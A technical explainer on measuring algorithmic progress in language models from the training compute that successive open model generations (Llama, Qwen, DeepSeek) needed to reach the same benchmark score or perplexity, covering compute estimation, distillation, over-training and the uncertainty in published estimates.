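# Estimating algorithmic progress from the training compute that successive open model families need for the same performance

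## What it means to measure efficiency at fixed performance

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the improvement that comes from better training methods and data rather than more computing power. Researchers usually measure it by how much less computation a newer model needed to reach the same performance as an older one. Open families of language models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, suit this method because their developers often publish each model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, which is enough to roughly estimate the training computation.

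Take two invented models. Model A comes out in June, and its developer spent 9 × 10^23 arithmetic operations on training it. Model B comes out the following June, gets the same score on the same test, and took 3 × 10^23. The compute-efficiency gain between the two dates is the old figure divided by the new one, which is 3. Exactly a year separates the releases, so the annual rate is also 3× a year. Had B appeared after six months, the same gain would imply 9× a year, and after two years only about 1.7×. For models released m months apart:

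annual rate = (compute of A ÷ compute of B)^(12/m)

Some papers give a halving time instead, the number of months in which the compute needed for a given score falls by half:

halving time = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(annual rate)

Other papers give the rate of progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Published central estimates for language models range from about 2× to about 60× a year, or about 0.3 to 1.8 orders of magnitude.

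| Annual rate | Halving time (months) | Orders of magnitude per year | Compute needed for the same score two years on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 | 0.48 | 1/9 |
| 10× | 3.6 | 1.00 | 1/100 |
| 60× | 2.0 | 1.78 | 1/3,600 |

In these comparisons, training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. It usually covers only the final pre-training run, the long stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and excludes failed runs, small trial runs and most of the later tuning. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, anyone can download, though the data and training code may still be secret. A family is a developer's named line of models, and a generation is one release in that line, usually several sizes that share one training recipe. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for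 AI Benchmarks*, instead treat Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 as three families because they want to hold the recipe fixed.

### Less compute, or a higher score

On a plot of score against training compute, a single training recipe traces a rising curve, since the same methods give a better model with more compute. A better recipe shifts the curve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names two ways to read this shift. The access effect is the shift to the left, which means that a given score costs less and more developers can afford it. The performance effect is the shift upwards, which means that a given budget buys a higher score. The paper's horizontal axis is dollars, so its measure of efficiency also includes cheaper chips, but both readings still apply when the axis is FLOP.

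In the invented example, the developer of A could adopt B's recipe, use 9 × 10^23 FLOP again, and end up with a better model than either. How much better depends on the slope of the curve. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the score, a threefold efficiency gain adds 4.8 points at unchanged compute. If a tenfold increase adds only 5 points, the same gain adds 2.4. This dependence is more troublesome when converting a score improvement into an efficiency gain. A 4.8-point improvement at equal compute implies a 3× gain with the steep slope and a 9× gain with the shallow one.

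This second reading leads to the idea of effective compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, defines it as the compute-efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute used. By this definition, B's 3 × 10^23 FLOP are equivalent to 9 × 10^23 FLOP at A's efficiency. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares this to adjusting money for inflation, except that a unit of compute achieves more over time.

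A single factor can describe the efficiency gain only if the new curve runs parallel to the old one. The retraining experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that the gain instead grows with the size of the training run. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* distinguishes between how much extra compute the methods of 2020 would need to match a model of 2024 and how much less compute the methods of 2024 would need to match a model of 2020. People often use the two interchangeably, but they may differ, and there is little reliable experimental evidence on how much. Observed models mostly provide evidence about the second, because developers don't go back and train enormous models with outdated methods.

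### The AlexNet measurement

The fixed-performance approach to neural networks goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Its reference point is AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet puts the correct label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks, mostly from existing open-source code, and counted the operations each one had used by the time it matched that accuracy. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it took 4 passes through the images instead of 90, and each pass used about half as many operations. Over seven years, the compute needed halved roughly every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year. Moore's law, the long-run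 improvement in hardware, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

Researchers who train their own models can stop each run when it reaches the target performance. People who study open language models can't do this, because a published Llama or Qwen model is already trained and has one final score. To compare two such models, they have to either find a pair with similar scores or correct for the difference.

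The 44× estimate was sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown calculate, the gain would have been 30× instead of 44×, for a difference of 0.3 percentage points in accuracy. Over seven years, this changes the annual rate only slightly, from 1.7× to 1.6×. Between two generations of an open family released a year apart, the same discrepancy would change the annual rate by a factor of about 1.5.

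The rate also varied by task. In machine translation, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used 61 times less compute to beat a system from three years earlier, which means the compute needed halved every six months. In Go, the compute needed fell eightfold in about a year, though Hernandez and Brown caution that one research group did most of this work.

### Which level of performance?

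*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) argues that estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on whether the fixed performance target is AlexNet's accuracy or something higher. An easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because early models could reach it with a moderate amount of extra compute. If the target is hard, better algorithms appear to account for nearly all the progress, because early methods might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach it.

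They measured how fast the required compute fell at five levels of ImageNet accuracy, this time counting only a model's single best guess. At 60%, slightly below AlexNet's level, the required compute halved every 7.7 months, which is roughly a 3× reduction per year. The halving time shortened to 6.7 months at 80% and 5.4 months at 84%. At 88%, about the accuracy of the best models then available, it was 0.67 months, or roughly a 250,000× reduction per year.

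The last number is not credible. The method breaks down close to the best score anyone has reached, where there are few models and little time between them. At lower scores the estimates are fairly steady, between about 3× and 5× a year. Hernandez and Brown also compared two targets and were surprised by how little the choice mattered. The halving time was 17 months at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, and 16 months at AlexNet's. But both targets were old by 2020, so this check could not have detected the breakdown near the best score. At nearly the same accuracy as AlexNet, Erdil and Besiroglu found a halving time of 7.7 months, about half of Hernandez and Brown's 16, using a different set of models and a different way of counting their compute. The result therefore depends on other choices as well as the threshold.

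Erdil and Besiroglu's solution was to drop the threshold and fit one statistical model to all the networks, with accuracy depending on compute, data and year. This gave a halving time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to efficiency gains of about 8× to 1.4× per year. The method needs more data than a threshold does, and it assumes a particular mathematical form for the relation between compute and performance. Researchers estimating progress in language models must also choose between setting a threshold at each score and fitting one equation to all the data.

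### Catching up and pushing ahead

Hernandez and Brown's measurement starts from AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet itself contributed. Earlier methods might have needed far more compute to classify images that well, but no one ran that experiment. Every measurement of this kind has the same gap, because it starts from the first model to reach a given score.

Measuring efficiency at fixed performance captures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to do something that some model can already do. Frontier progress is how much better the best model would get through improved methods alone if the leading developers froze their training budgets for a year. Expressing frontier progress in compute requires a counterfactual estimate of how far last year's methods would have had to be scaled up to match the new model. Hernandez and Brown define effective compute this way. They estimate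 that the effective compute of the largest experiments rose 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, multiplying the growth in actual compute (300,000×) by an efficiency gain of 25×. The 25× comes from AlexNet-level classifiers, which are far smaller than the largest runs of 2018. The calculation therefore applies a catch-up number at the frontier, and they say that this part of the paper is more speculative than the rest.

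A series of open models mostly measures catch-up to the frontier. The frontier is largely missing from the data because many of the strongest models are closed and their developers seldom disclose training compute. Developers of later open models know that a given score is possible and sometimes know how others reached it. They may also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model's compute usually isn't counted, so the new model appears to need very little. Epoch AI points out that this breaks the link between the two readings of the curve. If the largest model anyone has trained took 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce its abilities in a smaller model, which moves the curve left, but it doesn't give a developer with 10^25 FLOP anything better, so the curve doesn't move up. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models for a related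 reason, as they want to relate capability to the compute of the final training run alone.

Catch-up progress may be faster or slower than progress at the frontier. Distillation speeds up catch-up, but Hernandez and Brown argue that methods often improve most just before a capability first appears. They suggest that scaling up an early game-playing program until it matched AlphaGo, the system that mastered Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo used, or worse. A catch-up measurement would include none of that saving. Which effect is larger for today's language models is unknown. A measured rate of 10× a year for open models is therefore good evidence about how soon a smaller developer can match last year's leader, but much weaker evidence about what the leader will do next.

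### Who uses the rate

Forecasters need the rate of efficiency improvement because effective compute grows with both spending and efficiency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5× a year and that algorithmic efficiency improves 2× to 6× a year, citing a 2024 study. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grows 10× to 30× a year. The rate of efficiency improvement is also used to estimate whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a runaway acceleration.

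Regulators need this measure because a legal threshold in FLOP stays fixed while the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. If compute requirements fell 3× a year, a score that took 10^25 FLOP would take about 10^24 two years later; if they fell 10× a year, it would take 10^23. The article requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one as of April 2026, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within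 months. That number suggests the threshold is too low for current spending, while falling compute requirements let increasingly capable models stay below it.

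## Counting the models and estimating their training compute

Any estimate of the annual rate starts with a list of models, their release dates and a FLOP figure for each. Few developers publish the FLOP figure. For most open-weight models, researchers calculate it from the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processed in training:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

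The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the model does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, or four more per parameter. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, derives the rule this way. The other way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed they actually reached. Epoch prefers to count operations because developers often don't report that fraction, which is typically 30% to 50% for large runs.

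Text used twice in training counts twice. The rule leaves out part of the compute for the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others. That part grows as the text gets longer, but it is a small correction at the text lengths typical of pre-training.

### Three generations of Llama

For the largest model of Meta's first generation, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, give 65.2 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

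6 × 65.2 × 10^9 × 1.4 × 10^12 ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The reported hardware figures provide a check on the compute estimate. Each of the 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips processed around 380 tokens a second. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 149 trillion operations a second. The chip's peak is about 312 trillion, so the run would have reached 48% of peak, near the top of the usual range.

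*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 70 billion parameters and 2.0 trillion tokens for the next flagship, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Training took 1.72 million chip-hours, again on A100s, which implies that the chips ran at 43% of peak speed. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta states the same figure, but this is weak confirmation because Meta may have used the same rule. The paper also puts Llama 2's training data at 1.8 trillion tokens instead of 2.0 trillion, which would lower the estimate of Llama 2's compute by 10%.

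Training compute therefore rose 1.5-fold from the first flagship to the second and 45-fold from the second to the third. Scores rose too, so no later flagship matches an earlier one's performance with less compute.

### Mixture-of-experts models

All of these Llama models are dense, which means that every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. The rule then needs the active parameters, the ones that a single token passes through. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, on 14.8 trillion tokens:

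6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high. The model would then appear to have taken more compute than Llama 3.1 405B, when it took less than a tenth as much.

The hardware method is less reliable here. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia H800s. Dividing the training compute by that time gives about 340 trillion operations a second per chip. That is roughly 35% of the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but only 17% in the faster 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek adopted to save time and memory. An estimate based only on the chip-hours and an assumed 40% of the 8-bit peak would be about 2.3 times too high. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so low-precision training makes a model cheaper but not more efficient on this measure.

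### The families and their generations

The table lists open-weight releases up to February 2026 for which both numbers are available. The figures for Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Trinity Large come from *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that applies the same rule to its comparison models. The survey *Large Language Models* (2024) gives the release months of the first two Llama generations. B stands for billion and T for trillion.

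| Release | Date | Sizes | Training tokens | Compute of the largest size listed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | February 2023 | 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B | 1.0T for the two smaller sizes, 1.4T for the others | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 2.0T | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8B, 70B | about 15T | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | about 15T; 15.6T for 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 |
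| Llama 3.2 (text only) | September 2024 | 1B, 3B | 9T | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 72B (largest) | 18T | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 1.7B, 4B, 8B, among others | 36T | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671B, 37B active | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 671B, 37B active | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Trinity Large | by February 2026 | 400B, 13B active | 17T | 1.3 × 10^24 |

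These rows contain 21 models but only seven independently dated recipes: three from Llama, two from Qwen, and one each from DeepSeek and Trinity. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 came out three months apart, with 8B and 70B models in both and about the same amount of data, so they are best treated as one generation. The small Llama 3.2 models belong to it too because they drew directly on Llama 3.1. DeepSeek-V3-0324 is an update with the same size and token count as DeepSeek-V3, as *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it. Estimating a rate within a family requires two generations, and the table contains only three such pairs: Llama 1 to Llama 2, Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.

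A fuller list would add Llama 4, DeepSeek-V2, the older Qwen generations, Google's Gemma, and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, but it would still be short. A family that started in early 2023 and released a new generation every eight months would have about six generations by late 2026, and so only five changes between successive generations to measure.

### Why more sizes don't mean more dates

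The four Llama 1 models span a 14-fold range of training compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, they scored 35.1%, 46.9%, 57.8% and 63.4%, from smallest to largest. These scores show how much Meta's early 2023 training recipe gained from extra compute, but not how the recipe improved over time, because all four models came out together.

The three sizes of Llama 2 do not provide three independent measurements of progress since Llama 1, because they share a data mix, an architecture and a team. If the Llama 2 data suited MMLU unusually well, all three sizes would benefit, and averaging over them would not remove the error. A regression that treats each model as a separate observation will therefore understate the uncertainty in its estimate.

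Several model sizes per generation are still useful because they show how steeply the score rises with compute. But few generations have enough sizes. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three generations, all of them Llama, with four models in each.

The recipe varies slightly even within a generation. The two smaller Llama 1 models trained on fewer tokens and at a higher learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. In Llama 2, only the larger models use grouped-query attention, which makes a model more efficient to run. These differences are small compared with the changes between generations, but the slope includes their effects as if they were due to compute.

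### What the figure leaves out

The 6ND rule, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, covers one training run. Work outside that run distorts the estimated rate of progress only if its share of the total compute changes between the older and newer models. If both estimates miss half the true compute, their ratio is still right, but if only the newer one does, the compute-efficiency gain comes out twice as large as it should. Most of these omissions have grown over time, so they make progress look faster than it is.

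Teacher models are the clearest case of compute that the rule leaves out. In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from the word that actually comes next. In one form of distillation, it also learns from the probabilities that a stronger model assigns to every possible next word. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B this way, with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as teachers, according to *AdditiveLLM* (2025). The rule puts the student's training compute at 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Training the two teachers took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 130 times as much. Running the teachers also takes compute, at two operations per parameter for each token. If both had processed all 9 trillion of the student's training tokens, that would have taken another 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, 26 times the student's own figure.

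Whether to count the teachers' training compute depends on what the rate is for. A developer who wants to match a known score with little compute can often use an existing teacher, so it is reasonable to leave out the compute that trained it. It is harder to justify leaving out the compute used to run the teacher, which the developer has to provide. For someone who wants to know how quickly training methods are improving, the teacher's training matters too, because without it the student would have needed a different and probably longer run. Dropping distilled models, as Ho and colleagues do, only partly solves the problem, because developers don't always disclose distillation.

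Milder forms of distillation are easy to overlook. Ho and colleagues kept the smaller Llama 3.1 models because, as far as they knew, Meta had not distilled them. Yet *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* states that Meta used the 405B flagship to improve the smaller models in post-training, the tuning that follows pre-training. When benchmark scores come from the tuned versions, this raises the small models' scores relative to the large one's and makes extra compute look less useful than it was. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) describes a more direct case, in which Llama 4 Maverick, with 17 billion active parameters, was distilled from a model with 288 billion.

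Synthetic data, text written by another model, has a similar effect. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter of the generator, while training on it takes six per active parameter of the student. A generator with more than three times the student's active parameters therefore uses more compute to write a text than the student uses to learn from it once. The generator uses even more compute per token of training data if the developer discards much of its output. Developers also use models to select data. For Llama 3, Meta used Llama 2 to rate the quality of sample documents, then trained small classifiers on the ratings. That probably took little compute compared with the main run, but the rule doesn't count any of it.

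A developer can also prune a large trained model, deleting some of its parameters and then training what remains. Suppose a developer cut Llama 3.1 8B down to 3 billion parameters and trained the result on another trillion tokens. Applying the rule only to this further training would give 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about one-fortieth of the total compute used to train the original model and the pruned one. Epoch AI avoids this error when the developer discloses the original model, because it includes the compute of any pre-trained model used as a component.

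Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that succeed, once used too little compute to matter. For DeepSeek-V3, all of post-training took 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%. That stage also used reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, whose own training is not included in the 5,000 hours. Epoch AI records the compute of fine-tuning separately from the main figure. *LLMs4All* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, as a model of the same size as DeepSeek-V3 that owes its stronger reasoning largely to reinforcement learning. A comparison that counts only pre-training would therefore show an improvement in one month with no extra compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, notes that post-training generally uses much less compute than pre-training, but that this may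 not last. If reinforcement learning came to use as much compute as pre-training, ignoring it would double the apparent gain over a model trained without it.

DeepSeek's totals also exclude its earlier research and the trial runs in which it tested designs. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the original papers. A quarter needed almost none. Among the rest, the compute per innovation grew about 2.5× a year, though this omits most failed attempts. Leaving out research makes sense when estimating the compute needed to repeat a training run with known methods, but it is misleading when estimating the compute that was needed to discover them.

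### Small models that train for too long

Algorithmic progress looks slower when developers train small models on more text than is compute-optimal, because reaching the same score then takes more training compute than necessary. The compute-optimal split between model size and amount of text is the one that gives the best score for a fixed amount of compute. A common guideline puts it at about 20 tokens per parameter; Touvron, Lavril and colleagues cite a recommendation of 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model. They deliberately trained their smaller models on more text than this ratio suggests, because a small model trained for longer costs less to run than a larger one that performs as well.

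Later developers went much further:

| Generation | Tokens per parameter, largest model | Tokens per parameter, smallest model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 21 | 149 |
| Llama 2 | 29 | 286 |
| Llama 3.1 | 39 | about 1,900 |

Qwen3-1.7B was trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter. Such models are efficient to run, but the same training compute could have produced a better, larger model.

Comparing models by training compute alone can hide most of the progress between two generations. Llama 2 70B scored 68.9% on MMLU in July 2023. A year later, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.4% with the same number of worked examples. Training took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP for the first model and about 7.2 × 10^23 for the second, so the apparent gain is less than 1.2× in a year. But the second model has about a ninth as many parameters. Under the guideline of 20 tokens per parameter, Meta could have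 spent the same compute on a model with roughly 77 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. Meta released no such model, so we can't tell from the Llama data how much better it would have scored.

The largest models of each generation are safer to compare than the smallest. Between Llama 1 and Llama 3.1, the ratio of training tokens to parameters less than doubled for the largest models but rose more than tenfold for the smallest. Meta also describes the 405B model as approximately compute-optimal for its budget. But each family has only one largest model per generation, which leaves even fewer models to work with.

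### How large the errors are

Epoch AI labels each record in its database Confident, Likely or Speculative. These labels correspond to 90% intervals that extend a factor of 3, 10 or about 30 in either direction from the recorded value. Each label covers training compute, parameter count and dataset size, and reflects whichever is least certain.

A comparison of two models combines the errors in both compute estimates. If two Confident estimates are independent and each could be off by the full factor of 3, the ratio between them has a 90% interval of about a factor of 4.7 in either direction, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A measured gain of 3× over one year could then be anything from 0.6× to 14×. With two Likely estimates, the ratio could be off by a factor of 26.

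These intervals are much too wide for the Llama flagships. Meta published the models' parameter and token counts, and the chip-hours for the first two generations are consistent with the compute estimates these counts give. The estimates of pre-training operations are probably right to within 10% or 20%. Uncertainty about teacher models, synthetic data and over-training matters far more, and the confidence labels don't cover whether the final training run is the right thing to count.

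Ordinary mistakes can also distort the estimates. Some sources count a multiplication and an addition as a single operation, which halves the total. *UberWeb* lists a "Llama-3.2-8B", a size that Meta did not release in that generation; the 15 trillion tokens beside it match Llama 3.1 8B. *Evolution of meta's llama models* dates Llama 3.1 to 2023, but it came out in July 2024. Using the earlier date would leave very little time between Llama 2 and its successor, which would greatly inflate the annual rate of progress.

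When a developer doesn't publish the token count, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores, based on how scores relate to compute in models whose compute is known. These estimates can't be used to measure algorithmic progress, since a model that scores well because of better methods would receive a high compute estimate, hiding its efficiency gain. Epoch AI advises leaving such estimates out of any analysis of how benchmark scores relate to compute, so a generation with no token count may drop out of the series.

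## Holding perplexity fixed

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, so the most direct way to hold performance fixed is to fix how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. The standard measure is cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in a test text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss.

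Suppose a test text has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, without their minus signs, are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39. Their average is 1.39, so the model's perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

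### Bits per byte

Perplexity is an average per token, and developers split text into tokens differently. The model in the example gives the whole text a probability of 1/256. Another model might give the text the same probability but use a tokenizer (the program that does the splitting) that splits it into eight shorter tokens. Its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, although it predicts the text no better.

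Bits per byte avoids this by dividing by the length of the text itself. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an unaccented English letter takes one. A probability of 1/256 corresponds to 8 bits, because 256 is 2^8. If the text is 16 bytes long, both models get 0.5 bits per byte. In general:

bits per byte = (loss ÷ ln 2) × (tokens ÷ bytes)

The Llama family needs this correction because comparing raw perplexities would make Llama 3 look worse than it is. Llama 3 has a larger vocabulary than Llama 2, and Meta reports that its average token covers 3.94 characters of English instead of 3.17. A model that predicted English at 0.6 bits per byte would have a perplexity of about 3.7 with Llama 2's tokenizer and 5.1 with Llama 3's.

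### A scaling law that includes the date

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of progress at fixed perplexity. It covers the years 2012 to 2023, from early recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, to large transformers. Ho also led *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which is a separate study.

They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. For 231 models, they had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and amount of training data that the analysis needed. The test texts were Penn Treebank, a small collection of mostly newspaper text, and two versions of WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles. They excluded distilled and pruned models, and kept at most three models per paper so that no paper would count too heavily.

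Their starting point was the Chinchilla scaling law, an equation from 2022 that predicts a transformer's loss from its number of parameters N and its training data D:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, and that both grow exponentially:

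effective N = N × e^(g_N × t)
effective D = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates. Putting the effective values into the scaling law gives the equation they fitted:

loss = (A/N^α) × e^(−a × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b × t)

The two new parameters, a and b, measure how fast each error term shrinks over time when N and D are fixed. The growth rates are g_N = a/α and g_D = b/β. Ho and colleagues dropped E because they couldn't estimate it reliably from their data. They gave A and B separate values for each test text, which helps with the tokenizer problem because most models tested on the same text had vocabularies of similar size.

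They compared about 90 variants of the equation by leaving out one model at a time, fitting each variant to the rest, and checking its prediction for the omitted model. The preferred variant explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. One other variant predicted slightly better, but it had two more parameters and a separate rate of progress for each test text.

### From the fitted parameters to eight months

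Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. In the first version of the paper, a preprint, Ho and colleagues estimate α at 0.068, a at 0.004, β at 0.040 and b at 0.036. Then:

g_N = 0.004 ÷ 0.068 ≈ 0.06 per year
g_D = 0.036 ÷ 0.040 = 0.90 per year
g_N + g_D ≈ 0.96 per year

A growth rate of 0.96 means that effective compute rises by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year. The halving time is 12 × ln 2 ÷ 0.96, or about 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report a median of 8.4 months after refitting the equation to many resampled versions of the data. The often-quoted figure of 3× a year comes from rounding this to eight months.

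The definition of D affects this result more than almost any other choice. Ho and colleagues used the size of the training dataset, but the 6ND rule needs the number of tokens processed, which counts text again each time it is repeated. Some of the papers report 100 to 1,000 passes through the same data. In the later, published version, using tokens processed and dropping the models whose number of passes is unknown cuts the halving time from 6.1 months to 3.0, which raises the rate of progress from 3.9× to 16× a year. If those models are kept and assumed to have made a single pass, the interval becomes wide enough to include no progress. Ho and colleagues prefer dataset size because repeated passes bring diminishing returns. That is sensible for predicting loss, but repeated passes still use compute, so their rate only approximates the fall in training FLOP.

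They also held perplexity fixed directly, by taking models that performed about as well as a reference model and fitting a line to their compute over time. In the preprint, the compute needed halves every 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM, an Nvidia model, every 5.9 months at the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 and every 6.9 months at that of DeepMind's Gopher. In the published version, the Megatron-LM figure is 11.7 months, and a newer reference model, ALiBi, gives 16.6 months. At those two published rates, the compute needed falls by only 2.0× and 1.7× a year, well below the rate from the fitted equation.

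The direct method is crude, though. To find enough models, Ho and colleagues treated any loss between 2.87 and 3.06, or perplexity between 17.6 and 21.3, as equal to Megatron-LM's. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so the models they treated as equal could be almost two years of progress apart.

The pooled rate, compounded from 2014 to 2023, gives a total gain of about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues caution that they never observed a gain of even 10,000× between actual models. Retraining experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* account for 6,930×, most of it from improvements that work better at larger scale.

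Ho and colleagues estimate that one invention, the transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 9.6, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. Without that factor, the total reduction over nine years falls from 22,000× to roughly 2,300×, or 2.4× a year. Llama and Qwen have used transformers from the start, so their later versions can't gain from switching to them. However, Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown after the transformer arrived, although their data were too sparse to detect a small one.

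### Better use of parameters or of data?

In the calculation above, data efficiency accounts for 0.90 of the total growth rate of 0.96, but this does not reliably show that nearly all progress came from better use of data. In the published version, the estimate of a is slightly negative, which would mean that models used their parameters a little less efficiently each year. Epoch AI notes that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result, with most of the gain coming from parameters.

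A hypothetical example shows why the split is so unstable. Two models released a year apart have the same number of parameters and the same amount of training data. The older has a loss of 3.00, with 1.50 from each error term, and the newer has a loss of 2.94. Shrinking either term by 0.06 explains the improvement equally well. Telling the two explanations apart requires models with very different ratios of parameters to data, because better use of parameters would most help small models trained on a lot of text, while better use of data would most help large models trained on little text. The perplexity data are too noisy to show which happened.

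When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to resampled data, a high value of a therefore usually came with a low value of b. Their sum was positive in about 95% of the resamples. The data clearly show that loss fell at a given N and D, but not which term fell.

The total efficiency gain still depends somewhat on the split between parameters and data, because α and β differ. With the published version's values of 0.083 and 0.030, attributing the whole 0.06 to parameters gives a gain of about 1.6× a year, and attributing it all to data gives 3.9×. This range is narrow compared with the uncertainty about the split, but too wide to support a precise annual rate.

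### Why the published intervals differ

The preprint's abstract gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, and Epoch AI's summary repeats it. The abstract that Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The 90% interval is wider, though it should normally be narrower than the 95% one.

Most of the difference comes from the sources of uncertainty each interval includes. The interval in the preprint's abstract came from the preferred equation alone. The one in the NeurIPS abstract pools results from many equations, so it also reflects uncertainty about which equation is right. The preprint also reported a pooled interval, but not in its abstract.

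| Version | Equations | Central halving time (months) | Interval (months) | Level | Interval as an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 95% | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Preprint | Pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 | 95% | 1.6× to 256× |
| NeurIPS | Preferred | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 | 90% | 2.1× to 12× |
| NeurIPS | Pooled | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 | 90% | 1.4× to 133× |
| NeurIPS | Pooled | 7.5 | 0.9 to 24.6 | probably 95% | 1.4× to about 10,000× |

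Ho and colleagues also made two revisions that changed the numbers. They rechecked their data and corrected errors, and they changed which fits they pooled. In the preprint, they pooled the ten best-performing fits, several of which could be versions of the same equation with different settings. For NeurIPS, they pooled one fit from each equation to better represent the disagreement between equations.

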